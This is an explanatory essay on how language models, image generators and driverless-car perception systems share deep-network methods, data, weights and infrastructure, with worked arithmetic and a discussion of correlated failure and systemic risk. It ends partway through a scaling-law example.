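# Deep neural networks as the common basis of language models, image generators and self-driving perception, and what that means for risk

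## What a deep neural network is, and what two AI systems can share

A deep neural network is a computer program made of many layers of simple arithmetic units. Its behaviour depends on millions or billions of numbers, which engineers set by training the program on examples rather than by hand. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, image generators such as Midjourney and the perception systems in driverless cars all run on deep neural networks. A perception system turns camera, laser and radar readings into an account of the road and what is on it. Engineers build these seemingly unrelated systems by the same method, which raises the question of whether they can also go wrong in the same way, or even at the same time.

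In *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), the driverless-taxi company Waymo says the industry used to write a separate module for each job, such as detecting pedestrians, tracking cars or telling when a light turns green. Waymo has since moved to fewer, larger networks, which it says benefit from the same scaling laws as language models (regularities that link a model's size and training data to its performance). The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 independent experts, lists language systems, image generators and navigation systems in one table of general-purpose AI, although its examples of navigation systems are mostly robots, not cars.

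### How a network learns

A single unit multiplies each of its input numbers by a weight and adds up the results. It usually then applies a small extra step, such as replacing any negative sum with zero, before passing the result on. A layer is many units side by side, and a deep network is many layers in a row, each of which takes the previous layer's output as its input. Without the extra step, a hundred layers could do no more than one, because their weights could all be combined into the weights of a single layer.

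The input must also consist of numbers. A photograph is represented by the brightness values of its pixels, and text by a numerical code for each token, which is a word or part of one. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the early layers of an image network learn to detect edges and basic shapes, and deeper layers combine these into patterns such as faces. The network develops its edge detector during training, without a programmer writing it.

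Engineers train a network using a score for how wrong it is, called the loss. For a network that predicts a quantity, a common choice is the squared error, which is the square of the difference between the prediction and the right answer. For a language model, the loss is high when the model gave a low probability to the word that came next. Training a network means searching for weights that keep the loss low over a very large number of examples.

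The usual way to search for good weights is gradient descent. The gradient gives, for each weight, the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. The training software moves every weight a small step in the opposite direction, then recalculates the gradient and repeats. For example, the smallest possible network multiplies its input by a single weight. If the weight is 0.5 and the input is 2, the network outputs 1, while the right answer in this example is 2.

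- Prediction: 0.5 × 2 = 1
- Squared error: (1 − 2)² = 1
- Gradient: 2 × (1 − 2) × 2 = −4
- New weight, with a step size of 0.1: 0.5 − 0.1 × (−4) = 0.9
- New prediction: 0.9 × 2 = 1.8
- New squared error: (1.8 − 2)² = 0.04

The gradient is negative, meaning the loss falls as the weight rises, so the step increases the weight. A second step would bring the weight to 0.98 and the error to 0.0016. Too large a step size can make the error worse. With 0.3 instead of 0.1, the first step would take the weight to 1.7, well past the correct value of 1, and the error would grow to 1.96.

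In a deep network, a weight in an early layer affects the loss only through the layers after it. Backpropagation accounts for this by starting from the error at the output and working back layer by layer, multiplying as it goes. Suppose a second weight, equal to 1, follows the first, so that the prediction is 0.5 × 2 × 1 = 1 as before. The second weight's input is 1, so its gradient is 2 × (1 − 2) × 1 = −2. For the first weight, the procedure carries the error back through the second weight and multiplies by the original input, which gives a gradient of 2 × (1 − 2) × 1 × 2 = −4. One backward sweep computes the gradients for every weight, even in a large network, with only a few times the computation needed to make a prediction. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, has 175 billion parameters, nearly all of them weights.

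The arithmetic is the same whether the numbers stand for words, pixels or laser readings, so the method is easy to apply to different kinds of data. However, *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues, 2021) points out that the behaviour of such a system is "implicitly induced rather than explicitly constructed", and traces both the scientific excitement and the anxiety about unexpected consequences to this fact. For example, an engineer cannot look up the line of code that makes a network mistake a shadow for a pedestrian.

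### How one model becomes many

Before training, engineers choose the network's architecture, which is how many layers it has and how its units connect. Most leading language models use an architecture called the transformer. Two networks with the same architecture can behave quite differently because their weights differ.

Developers today often train a network in stages. The first and most expensive is pretraining, which uses a large, broad set of data and has no particular product in mind. To pretrain BERT, an influential language model, Google's researchers hid words in ordinary sentences and trained the network to fill them in. The right answers were already in the text, so nobody had to label anything. Fine-tuning is a later, smaller stage that starts with the pretrained weights and adjusts them. A hospital supplier, for example, might take a general model and train it further on a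 large set of radiological images.

A foundation model is a model trained on broad data that its developers or others can adapt to a wide range of tasks. Bommasani and colleagues coined the term and gave BERT as an example. They reported that by 2021 Google's search engine used BERT as one of its signals, and almost all of the best language-processing models were adaptations of BERT or a few similar models. Stanford HAI's *Reflections on Foundation Models* (2021), by two of the same researchers, explains that they chose the word "foundation" because such a model is unfinished and somebody has to build on it before it is useful. They also call the concentration on a few models a "double-edged sword", because engineers can repair a fault once in the shared model, but a fault there can also spread to every product built on it.

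Distillation is another way to make one model from another. Engineers train a smaller "student" model to imitate the outputs of a large "teacher" model. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) explains that the company's best models are too big to make decisions in real time on board a vehicle, so it distils them into students that can.

### Four things two systems can share

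Bommasani and colleagues describe the field's history as one of growing uniformity. With machine learning, many applications came to share the same learning algorithm. With deep learning, from around 2010, they came to share the same architectures, and with foundation models, the same model. Two AI systems can therefore "have the same basis" in different senses, and evidence about one kind of sharing may not be evidence about another. There are four levels of sharing to distinguish, and each can be illustrated with a pair of bakeries.

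*The Cake that is Intelligence and Who Gets to Bake it* (2025) uses the word "recipe" for the standard approach in AI, which is a deep network, nowadays generally a transformer, trained with backpropagation. An image generator and a driverless car from two unconnected companies share at least this method, and possibly nothing more. A flaw in the method itself would affect both systems, but a mistake one company made in applying it would not affect the other company's system.

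Two AI systems can share training data, like two bakers who buy flour from the same mill. If the flour is bad, both bakers' loaves suffer even if their recipes differ. Researchers routinely share datasets. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) note in *Picking on the Same Person* that ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, has supported thousands of computer vision researchers. Distillation is also a form of data sharing, at least when the student model starts with its own weights, because the student trains on the teacher model's outputs.

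**Weights.** Two products that run the same weights are copies of one model, and two fine-tuned versions of one pretrained model start from the same weights but are trained further in different ways. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Image Model Card* (2025) states that the image generator "is based on Gemini 3 Pro", the company's general model, and refers readers to that model's card for the architecture and training data. Waymo's cars use a vision-language model, which takes images and text together, and Waymo says it trained this model "using Gemini" and fine-tuned it on driving data. Neither document specifies how much of the original weights carried over, so the claim that these systems share weights with Gemini is an inference, though a reasonable one.

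Waymo describes vision-language models like Gemini as too slow for real-time control. They instead give the driving system hints about unusual situations, such as a police officer directing traffic by hand, while a faster network handles immediate reactions. A separate layer checks each planned path before the car follows it. How much a fault in a shared model would affect the driving therefore depends on the whole system as well as the model's weights.

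Two AI systems can share infrastructure, such as servers, software or an operator. A failure in any of these can stop both systems, even if their models have nothing in common. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other parts. Any of those other parts can fail even when nothing is wrong with the models' weights.

The levels overlap. Products with the same weights also share the method and data used to produce those weights, but systems can share infrastructure and nothing else. The following sections assign each study and incident to one or more of these levels.

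### Failing in the same way and failing together

Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, told Axios (*Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*, 2026) that even the best AI models still hallucinate, meaning they produce confident output with no basis in fact. He said a chatbot user can reload the page, but a car has no such option. If a chatbot invents a court case on Monday and a car's network reports a nonexistent obstacle on Thursday, the two have failed *in the same way*, meaning they made the same type of error, but the two failures are unrelated.

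Systems fail *together* when they fail at the same time or on the same input. For example, an outage can take down a thousand chatbots at once. Two models also fail together if they give the same wrong answer to the same question, even a week apart, and checking one against the other won't reveal the error.

Nuclear engineers have had to be exact about this for decades, because a reactor's backup pump is little help if it fails along with the main one. The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, recognises a common-cause failure only if two or more components fail or degrade because of a single shared cause and a "coupling mechanism" that connects them to it, and do so close enough together in time to put the safety function in doubt. According to the NRC's *Item C-13*, such failures can happen when identical components face identical conditions, when one failure sets off the next, or when a single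 fault disables several components at once.

AI systems that share a weakness fail together only when something triggers it in all of them at once. If the networks in a fleet of cars all misread heavy snow, the cars will fail one at a time in scattered snow showers, but all over the city on the morning of a blizzard.

Systems have *correlated failures* when they fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent. Bommasani and colleagues (2022) measure this by dividing the observed rate of joint failure by the rate expected under independence. A ratio above 1 indicates correlation.

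The term *monoculture* comes from farming, where a single pest can destroy a field planted with one crop. Researchers define it more or less strictly. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) use it to mean that one algorithm makes all the decisions in a domain, such as hiring. Bommasani and colleagues (2022) also apply it to similar systems that share components, such as training data. An image generator and a self-driving car from two unconnected companies are clearly not a monoculture in the strict sense, but they might count as one in the looser sense.

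The meaning of *systemic risk* is even less settled. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the term for whatever results from the wide deployment of highly capable AI across society, including effects on jobs, while the European Union's AI Act uses it for "risks of large-scale harm" from general-purpose models. When considering shared foundations, it is more useful to define systemic risk narrowly, as the risk of harm that affects many users or services at once or spreads from one to another.

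There are three main views on how much the common basis adds to that risk. The first, held by Bommasani and colleagues in their 2021 report, is that it makes large failures more likely, because uniformity creates single points of failure and every adapted model inherits the defects of the model it was adapted from. The second is that the common basis is harmless or even an advantage. Hedden and Raghavan defend part of this view, arguing that monoculture in hiring does less damage than its critics suppose and may make discrimination easier to detect. The third is that the danger comes from shared models and suppliers, not from the shared method, so a thousand separately trained networks would be less of a worry than one network used by a thousand customers.

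## How the same method writes text, makes images and reads the road

Whether the shared method adds to the risk depends partly on how much of it the three applications have in common. In all three, engineers train a deep network by gradient descent, but they use different data and different losses. A language model learns to predict the next token, most image generators learn to remove noise from a picture, and a driving system learns to identify what is around the car and where the car should go. At least one recent driving model combines the language model's loss with one closely related to the image generator's.

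### Text: predicting the next token

Suppose a language model receives the phrase "the river bank". Its software splits the phrase into tokens, here probably one per word, and looks up each token's embedding, a list of numbers learned in training that represents the token inside the network. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) introduced the transformer as a translation system in *Attention Is All You Need*. Their English-German version had a vocabulary of about 37,000 tokens and gave each one an embedding of 512 numbers. They added a second list of 512 numbers to represent the token's position, because the rest of the architecture has no built-in way to represent word order.

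So far, nothing in the numbers for "bank" depends on whether the text is about rivers or money. The transformer brings in that context through attention, an operation that mixes information from other tokens into each one. The network multiplies each token's list of numbers by three tables of learned weights, which gives three new lists called the query, the key and the value. One token's query and another token's key together determine how much the second token counts for the first. The values contain the information that the network then mixes in. Vaswani and colleagues write the whole operation as:

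Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Q, K and V are tables of queries, keys and values, with one row for each token. The ᵀ turns the rows of K into columns, so multiplying Q by Kᵀ gives the dot product of every query with every key. To take a dot product, the software multiplies two lists number by number and adds the results. The letter d is the length of each query and key. Softmax turns a row of scores into positive weights that add up to 1, by raising e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and dividing each result by their total.

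For example, suppose d is 4, and the query for "bank" has a dot product of 0 with the key for "the", 4 with the key for "river" and 2 with the key for "bank".

- Scores after dividing by √4 = 2: 0, 2 and 1
- e to the power of each score: 1, 7.39 and 2.72, which add up to 11.11
- Attention weights: 0.09, 0.67 and 0.24

The result for "bank" is the sum of 9% of the value for "the", 67% of the value for "river" and 24% of its own value. Later layers can use this result to tell a riverside from a lender. Dividing by √d stops the scores from growing as the lists get longer. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that very large scores would push softmax into a range where the gradients are tiny, and a network with tiny gradients barely learns.

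The original transformer ran eight attention operations side by side in each attention layer, each with its own weights, and then passed each token separately through a small ordinary network. A transformer that generates text also needs a mask, which sets the scores of all later tokens to minus infinity so that softmax gives them a weight of zero. Without the mask, the network could copy the next word from the training text instead of learning to predict it.

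After the last layer, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and another softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The loss for one prediction is −log p(correct token), using the natural logarithm. If the model gives the correct token a probability of 0.25, the loss is 1.39. At 0.9 the loss is 0.11, and at 0.01 it is 4.61, so confident mistakes produce the largest losses.

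The gradient of this loss with respect to the correct token's score is p − 1, which is −0.75 in the example. For every other token's score, it is that token's probability. A step of gradient descent therefore raises the correct token's score and lowers the others in proportion to the probability the model gave them.

To write an answer, the software picks a token according to the probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again. It keeps the keys and values of earlier tokens in memory, in the KV cache, to avoid recomputing them each time. The answer appears piece by piece, and longer answers take more time.

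A model that continues text convincingly may still be a poor assistant. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), a paper by the chip company NVIDIA about a driving model, describes next-token prediction as only a proxy for what developers want, and lists harmful text among the results. Developers usually train the model further, for example with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare the model's answers and the training makes the kind they prefer more likely.

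### Images: learning to remove noise

Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, showed that a network could make high-quality pictures by learning to undo damage. They took pictures from a training set, added random noise to them and trained a network to estimate the noise. Their process has 1,000 steps, with slightly more noise at each one, but a formula gives the picture at any step directly:

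noisy picture = √ᾱ × original + √(1 − ᾱ) × noise

ᾱ (alpha-bar) falls from almost 1 at the first step to almost 0 at the last. With the settings Ho and colleagues chose, the formula multiplies the original by only about 0.006 at step 1,000, so almost only noise is left. The network receives the noisy picture and the step number, and estimates the noise the researchers added. Its loss is the squared error of that estimate.

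The arithmetic for a single pixel shows how an estimate of the noise gives an estimate of the picture. In this example, the pixel has a brightness of 0.6 on a scale from −1 to 1, ᾱ is 0.64, and the noise is −0.5.

- Noisy pixel: 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × (−0.5) = 0.18
- The network's estimate of the noise: −0.3
- Squared error: (−0.5 + 0.3)² = 0.04
- Original brightness implied by the estimate: (0.18 + 0.6 × 0.3) / 0.8 = 0.45

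A perfect estimate of the noise would have given back 0.6. Nobody needs to label the pictures, because the researchers already know what noise they added.

To make a new picture, the software starts with pure noise, uses the network to estimate the noise in the image, removes a small part of that estimated noise and repeats. The version by Ho and colleagues also adds a little fresh noise at every step except the last. They got their best pictures by training with the plain squared error, a simplification of the loss they derived from theory. They compared the two losses on a standard set of small photographs using FID, which measures how far generated images differ statistically from real ones, with lower scores being better. The plain loss gave an FID of 3.17, against 13.51 for the original. They attribute the gain to the plain loss giving less weight to nearly clean pictures, so training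 concentrates on the harder cases.

A network trained this way makes pictures like those in its training set, but a user can't specify what it draws. To make that possible, developers train on pictures with captions. A text encoder, usually a transformer, converts the caption into embeddings, which the denoising network uses through attention. In *cross-attention*, the queries come from parts of the picture and the keys and values come from the words. If the prompt is "a red cup on a blue table", the word "red" can then affect the region where the cup is forming more than the region around it. *Scaling Diffusion Transformers Efficiently via μP* (2025) traces this use of cross-attention in diffusion transformers to a model called PixArt-α. It also describes a later design, MMDiT, which has separate weights for text and picture but processes both in one joint attention operation. Many generators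 strengthen the effect of the prompt by running the network with and without it and exaggerating the difference between the two estimates.

Ho and colleagues used a U-Net, a network that shrinks the picture in stages and then enlarges it again. It mostly used convolution, which applies the same small filter all over the picture, with attention at one stage. Peebles and Xie (2022), in *Scalable Diffusion Models with Transformers*, replaced the U-Net with a transformer. *TIDE* (2025) explains that a separate network first compresses the picture into a smaller grid of numbers, called a latent representation. The transformer then works on patches of this grid, much as a language model works on tokens.

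Peebles and Xie found that picture quality consistently improved when they gave the transformer more computation by adding layers or patches. Their largest model beat all earlier diffusion models on two standard tests in which the prompt was a category, such as a breed of dog, rather than a sentence. *Generative Models* (2026) counts diffusion transformers among the dominant designs today and gives OpenAI's video generator Sora and the Stable Diffusion 3 series as examples.

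Other image generators skip noise prediction and work like language models. An encoder turns each training picture into a sequence of image tokens, and a transformer learns to predict the next token with the loss −log p. OpenAI described the image generator it built into GPT-4o in 2025 as autoregressive, meaning that it produces output piece by piece, unlike the earlier DALL-E 3, which is a diffusion model. A generator can also combine the two methods, and companies often don't publish the details.

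### Driving: from sensor readings to a path

Vincent Vanhoucke, an engineer at Waymo, divides driving into four questions: where the car is, what is around it, what will happen next and what the car should do. Perception covers roughly the first two. In his talk *Foundation models For autonomous driving*, he presents the last two as a job for much the same kind of model that writes text.

The car takes in very different kinds of data. A camera records colour, so it can show the state of a traffic light or the words on a sign. Lidar sends out laser pulses and measures how long they take to return, which gives a cloud of points with precise distances. Radar measures speed and keeps working in heavy rain, fog or dust. Waymo also gives its cars detailed maps as another input, which helps when visibility is poor.

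The first layers turn these readings into features, which are lists of numbers that might represent an edge, a flat surface or part of a wheel. The system then matches features from different sensors. If lidar points lie in the same direction as a cyclist in the camera image, combining them gives both the cyclist's appearance and exact distance. The network uses the combined features to build a three-dimensional scene with the position, size, direction and type of each object, and usually the lanes.

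*Foundation Models for Autonomous Driving Perception* (Sathyam and Li, 2025) describes how older driving systems used a separate network for each task, which engineers trained on labels that people made by hand, such as a box drawn around every pedestrian. The loss for the type of object can be the same −log p that language models use, with p as the probability of the correct category instead of the correct token. The loss for a box measures how far its position and size are from those of the labelled box.

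Sathyam and Li, who work at the driverless-taxi company Zoox, write that networks of this kind often perform much worse on rare events or in new conditions. Labelling every rare event by hand is hardly possible, so developers increasingly pretrain on unlabelled data. In one method, they hide a large part of each image and train the network to reconstruct it, much as Google trained BERT to predict hidden words. They then use a smaller set of labelled examples to adapt the network to driving.

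Labels for movement are easier to get, because a recording of the street shows where each car, cyclist and pedestrian went a few seconds later, as well as the path the driver took. Waymo's research model MotionLM divides movement into small standard steps and treats them as a vocabulary. It predicts a trajectory, meaning a path with its timing, one step at a time, much as a language model predicts text.

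MotionLM also needed a second round of training, as chatbots do. In Vanhoucke's example, a simulated driver that had only learned to copy recorded driving came too close to a pedestrian, because copying had not taught it which parts of people's behaviour mattered. After further training on ranked trajectories, it yielded.

### Waymo's design and its history

In *EMMA*, Hwang, Xu and colleagues at Waymo (2024) tried to handle the whole driving task with a language model, fine-tuning Google's Gemini on driving recordings. The model received camera images and took all other input as text, including the car's recent positions and instructions such as "turn left". It also answered in text, writing the car's future path as pairs of coordinates and each object as seven numbers for position, size and direction, followed by the name of its type.

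EMMA learned by next-token prediction, and the only label it needed for the path was where the car had gone. The researchers also trained it to describe the scene, list the important objects and state a decision before giving the path. The labels for these explanations came from existing perception models, Gemini and a simple algorithm, without any human labelling. A version trained on path planning, object detection and lanes together did at least as well as separate models for each task.

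However, EMMA couldn't use lidar or radar, which limited its ability to estimate distances, and it needed more computing power than conventional models. Hwang and colleagues listed both as obstacles to using it on real roads. Waymo's co-chief executive Dmitri Dolgov has since called a single-model design like this "wildly inadequate" for full autonomy, in an interview for *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, an article in the AI newsletter Understanding AI.

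In December 2025 Waymo published an outline of the design it now uses, the Waymo Foundation Model. The description is the company's own and leaves out details such as the number of weights. It has two branches that feed into a third component:

- The *sensor fusion encoder* combines camera, lidar and radar readings over time. It produces a list of objects and their properties, along with learned embeddings, and is responsible for fast reactions.
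- The *driving vision-language model*, the Gemini-trained part, works from camera images. Waymo's example of its use is a burning vehicle on the road ahead. The lane beside it may be free, but the model can signal that the car should turn round or take another route.
- The *world decoder* takes in the output of both branches. It predicts what other road users will do, draws a detailed map and generates possible trajectories for the car, as well as signals for checking them.

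In early driving systems, a programmer decided what to record about another vehicle, such as its speed and whether its turn signal was on. Dolgov told Understanding AI that nobody could list all the variables a good driver needs. With embeddings, the system learns what to record during training. When the decoder's prediction differs from what happened in the recording, backpropagation carries the error into both branches, and the sensor fusion encoder learns to keep information that would have improved the prediction.

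Engineers call this end-to-end training. Waymo's Dragomir Anguelov points out that the term describes how engineers train a system, so a system with several components can qualify, though people sometimes use "end-to-end" to mean a single network that goes from pixels to steering. Waymo keeps the list of objects and lanes as an explicit output alongside the embeddings. If the car overlooks a pedestrian, engineers can check whether the pedestrian was on the list, which narrows down where the mistake happened.

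The distilled models on board have the same basic structure as the full ones, and a separate validation layer checks the trajectories they produce. According to Waymo, this layer compares each trajectory with physical limits and traffic laws, and acts as a backstop if a path breaks a limit or risks a collision. Waymo describes the layer as "AI-based" and says it uses reinforcement learning, so the software may be partly learned even if the rules it applies are fixed. Waymo gives no figures on how often the driving model and the validation layer go wrong in the same situation, so there is only the company's claim about how independent they are.

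Waymo also uses generative AI to simulate roads for testing. In February 2026 it introduced the Waymo World Model, built on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that generates interactive three-dimensional environments. Google DeepMind had pretrained Genie 3 on a very large collection of videos, and Waymo trained it further to produce lidar data as well as camera images. Engineers can change the simulated weather or traffic with a written instruction, or turn an ordinary dashcam video into a simulation of what a Waymo car's sensors would have recorded.

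Waymo's simulated examples include a tornado and an elephant on the road, which its cars are unlikely to meet in ordinary driving. Simulating such rare events is useful for testing, but their rarity makes the simulation hard to verify. If no Waymo car has recorded an elephant with lidar, engineers have no real recording to compare with the generated one. The pictures come from the same broad family of methods as the image generators described above, but they are made for a perception system rather than a person. Waymo also adapts its foundation model to drive, run simulations and grade driving.

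### Tesla, Wayve and Alpamayo

Tesla and the British company Wayve describe their systems as simpler than Waymo's. Wayve trains one transformer-based model for the whole driving task. Tesla used to divide the work among separate modules but replaced them with an end-to-end network. Its AI chief, Ashok Elluswamy, said the modules were much easier to debug, but that "codifying human values was really difficult". Tesla and Wayve expect a single large network to win in the long run, while Waymo argues that its extra components make the car faster and more accurate.

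Understanding AI argues that both sides exaggerate the difference. Without the sensor fusion encoder, Waymo's design would look much like the other two. A diagram of Wayve's model also includes a "safety expert sub-system" that the company has barely explained. The comparison relies on research papers, talks and interviews with executives, so it is better evidence of what the companies say about their designs than of what runs in their cars.

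NVIDIA's Alpamayo is easier to check, because the company has released its weights and the code for running it. The first model has about 10 billion parameters. NVIDIA's *Alpamayo 2 Super* (2026) describes a newer one with 34 billion, trained on roughly 115,000 hours of driving video. Both use cameras but not lidar or radar. NVIDIA's *LLM Info*, an overview of the project, says the models are meant to run in data centres, where carmakers can distil them into smaller models for vehicles.

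In *Latency Analysis and Optimization of Alpamayo 1 via Efficient Trajectory Generation*, Jeon, Lee and colleagues (2026) worked through the 3,462 lines of released code to see how Alpamayo 1 runs. The model takes the last four images from each of four cameras and cuts them into patches of 14 by 14 pixels. A vision encoder turns the patches into embeddings, and a language model writes a short explanation of what the car should do and why. A third transformer starts with a random sequence of movements and refines it ten times. It produces 64 pairs of numbers, each giving the car's acceleration and how sharply it turns, for the next 6.4 seconds. The third transformer has access to the scene and the explanation because its attention layers also use the language model's KV cache.

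*Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026) describes different losses for the explanation and the movements. The loss for the explanation is −log p for each correct token, as in a chatbot. The movements use *flow matching*, a close relative of diffusion. Engineers mix the correct movement with random noise, and the network learns to predict the direction from the noise to the correct movement. If the correct acceleration is 1 and the noise is −0.5, that direction is 1 − (−0.5) = 1.5. In use, the software adds a tenth of the predicted direction at each step, so ten steps of 0.15 lead from −0.5 to 1.

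During training, Alpamayo's language model also learns to write the movements as 128 tokens. On the road, writing them one at a time would be too slow, so NVIDIA added the flow-matching part. The engineers stop the gradient between this part and the language model, so the loss for the final path doesn't change the language model's weights.

The correct path comes from recorded driving, but the explanations needed labels. *Alpamayo-R1* reports that humans verified about a tenth of the labels and models such as GPT-5 wrote the rest. NVIDIA also used GPT-5 to grade a sample, and its grades agreed with those of human graders 92% of the time. In terms of the four levels of sharing, this driving model shares data with a chatbot and probably shares weights with one too. Jeon and colleagues found that the released version builds on Qwen3-VL, a general vision-language model from the Chinese company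 Alibaba. NVIDIA's paper names its own model, Cosmos-Reason, as the base, and Jeon and colleagues note that the two may not have identical weights.

NVIDIA reports a response time of 99 milliseconds in road tests. Jeon and colleagues measured much longer times, including a quarter of a second just to prepare the input, but they used a desktop machine and the released research code, so the figures aren't comparable. They also cut the total time by up to 69%, partly by generating one explanation for several candidate paths instead of one for each. The variety of paths hardly changed, which suggests that differences in the explanation's wording have little effect on where the car goes, or at least on how widely the paths spread. This is a reason to be somewhat cautious about NVIDIA's claim that the explanations make driving decisions easier to audit.

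### What the three applications share

The table compares typical systems and marks the entries that rest on a company's own statement.

| | Text | Images | Driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training method | Gradient descent with backpropagation | The same | The same |
| Architecture | Usually a transformer | Increasingly a transformer; earlier a U-Net | Increasingly transformers, often several together |
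| Loss | −log p of the correct token | Squared error on the noise, or −log p for image tokens | −log p for object types and tokens; distance from the correct box or path; flow matching in Alpamayo |
| Main training data | Text, then human ratings of answers | Pictures with captions | Sensor recordings, labels from people and from other models, and the paths that drivers took |
| Sensors | None; the user supplies the input | None; the user supplies a prompt | Cameras, lidar and radar at Waymo; cameras only in Alpamayo (companies' statements) |
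| Response time | Seconds are usually acceptable | Seconds are usually acceptable | A fraction of a second; 99 milliseconds for Alpamayo-R1 (NVIDIA's figure) |
| Hand-written checks | Filters for some content, but no general test of whether an answer is true | Filters for some content, but no general test of whether a picture is accurate | Physical limits and traffic laws, applied by a validation layer that is itself AI-based (Waymo's statement) |

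## Why one method displaced the others in all three fields

Until about 2012, engineers in each of the three fields had their own ways of writing human knowledge into a program, and a specialist in translation would have found little to reuse in software that recognised photographs. Deep networks took over first in image recognition, then in translation and last in driving. If they won because they work better, anyone who keeps a different kind of system as a safeguard has to accept worse performance, but if they won partly because they happened to suit the available chips, there may be good alternatives that few people have tried.

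### Photographs

Before 2012, image-recognition programs usually worked in two stages. The first computed features that researchers had designed by hand. SIFT, for example, records the directions in which brightness changes around many points in a picture, and a technique such as Fisher vectors combines these records into one long list of numbers. Only the second stage, a fairly simple classifier, learned from labelled examples.

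The annual ImageNet contest let researchers compare methods on the same photographs. For each photograph, a program could name five of 1,000 possible categories. The error rate is the share of photographs for which all five were wrong. The figures below come from *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), a history of the contest, and, for later years, the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026).

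| Year | Winner | Features | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | NEC | Hand-designed | 28.2% |
| 2011 | XRCE | Hand-designed | 25.8% |
| 2012 | AlexNet | Learned | 16.4% |
| 2013 | Clarifai | Learned | 11.7% |
| 2014 | GoogLeNet | Learned | 6.7% |
| 2015 | ResNet | Learned | 3.57% |
| 2017 | SENet | Learned | 2.25% |

AlexNet, which won the 2012 ImageNet competition, was a convolutional network with 60 million parameters that learned its features directly from the pixels. The runner-up used Fisher vectors and had an error of 26.2%, slightly worse than the previous year's winner, so progress with hand-designed features seems to have stalled. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) reported an error of 18.9% on the 2010 pictures, about nine points below that year's winner, so easier test pictures don't explain the improvement.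 For comparison, a trained human gets about 5% wrong.

By 2013 the vast majority of entries were deep convolutional networks. Object detection, where a program also has to find each object in the picture, changed more slowly. The 2013 detection winner still relied on hand-designed colour features and used a network only to re-score its results.

The transformer reached image recognition in 2020, when Google researchers cut pictures into patches and fed them in as if they were words. This *vision transformer* did worse than comparable convolutional networks when trained only on ImageNet's 1.3 million pictures, but better after pretraining on about 300 million. Image generators followed in 2022 with Peebles and Xie's diffusion transformer.

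### Translation

The older method in language was the n-gram model, which predicts the next word by counting which words most often followed the last few in a large collection of text. *One Billion Word Benchmark for Measuring Progress in Statistical Language Modeling* (Chelba, Mikolov and colleagues, 2013) reports a perplexity of 67.6 for a model that used the previous four words. Perplexity is e to the power of the average loss, so this model gave the correct word a typical probability of 1 in 67.6, or about 1.5%.

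A model based on counting can't use its counts for "the cat sat on" to predict what follows "the dog sat on". A neural network can give "cat" and "dog" similar embeddings and use what it learned about one for the other. Chelba and colleagues got their best results with a recurrent network, which reads one word at a time and carries forward a summary of the earlier words. *Character-Level Language Modeling with Hierarchical Recurrent Neural Networks* (2016) reports that a very large network of this type had since reached a perplexity of 30.0 on the same benchmark, which corresponds to a typical probability of 3.3% for the correct word.

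Phrase-based translation software pieced sentences together from a *phrase table*, a long list of phrases with their possible translations. Neural systems were less accurate at first. *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (Wu, Schuster and colleagues, 2016) reports that they were slow, handled rare words badly and sometimes left out part of a sentence. The recurrent neural system described in the paper was the first at Google to clearly beat the company's phrase-based one. When people compared the two side by side on simple, isolated sentences, the neural system made 60% fewer errors.

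The transformer came a year later. Vaswani and colleagues measured it by BLEU, which scores a translation from 0 to 100 by how many word sequences it shares with human translations. The transformer scored 28.4 from English to German. The best earlier system, which combined several networks, had scored 26.4 and taken more than three times as much computation to train. From English to French the gain was only half a point, but the earlier system had needed about 50 times as much computation. These savings in computation are stronger evidence for the transformer than the small gains in BLEU, which are weak evidence by themselves because Wu and colleagues had raised their system's BLEU score without human judges noticing any improvement.

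### Driving

Alex Kendall, the head of Wayve, said in an interview that Understanding AI quotes that the usual approach in 2017 was to break driving into components and "largely hand-engineer them". Wayve proposed a single network instead, and Tesla switched to a similar approach in about 2023.

No contest like ImageNet lets outsiders compare hand-coded and end-to-end cars on the same roads. The main evidence that the end-to-end approach is better is that competing companies have adopted it, but they may also have done so to attract investors. Understanding AI notes that Wayve and Tesla tell investors they are following the example of laboratories such as OpenAI, and that Wayve raised $1 billion this way.

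### Flexibility, features and scale

The *universal approximation theorem* explains very little of neural networks' success, though it is often given as an explanation. In 1989 George Cybenko proved, for one kind of network, that a single layer between input and output can approximate any continuous function over a limited range as closely as anyone likes, provided the layer has enough units. Polynomials have the same property, and so does a sufficiently large table of values. The theorem does not establish how many units a task needs, whether gradient descent will find the right weights or whether the result will work on new examples. Wu and colleagues found that simply stacking more recurrent layers stopped helping after about four and worked very poorly beyond eight, although a deeper network can represent more. Hand-designed features also continued to give better results for more than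 twenty years after Cybenko's proof. The theorem therefore has no bearing on whether a different kind of system would perform worse.

Learned features are a much better explanation. A person designing features has to guess in advance which ones will be useful, while a network adjusts its features whenever they lead to a mistake. AlexNet doesn't isolate the effect of learned features, because it also had a great many parameters and ran on faster chips than most of its rivals. However, learned features won in three fields with quite different data, which would be a strange coincidence if they weren't better. Anyone who wanted a hand-designed system as an independent check would have to accept many more errors. In Google's test, the backup translator would have made two and a half times as many as the main one.

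Networks also improve predictably as they grow. Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI fitted a *scaling law* to language models in 2020. For a model with N parameters, not counting embeddings, and enough training data, they found:

loss = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076

- 100 million parameters: a loss of 2.83, or a typical probability of 5.9% for the correct token
- 1 billion parameters: a loss of 2.38, or a typical probability of 9.3%

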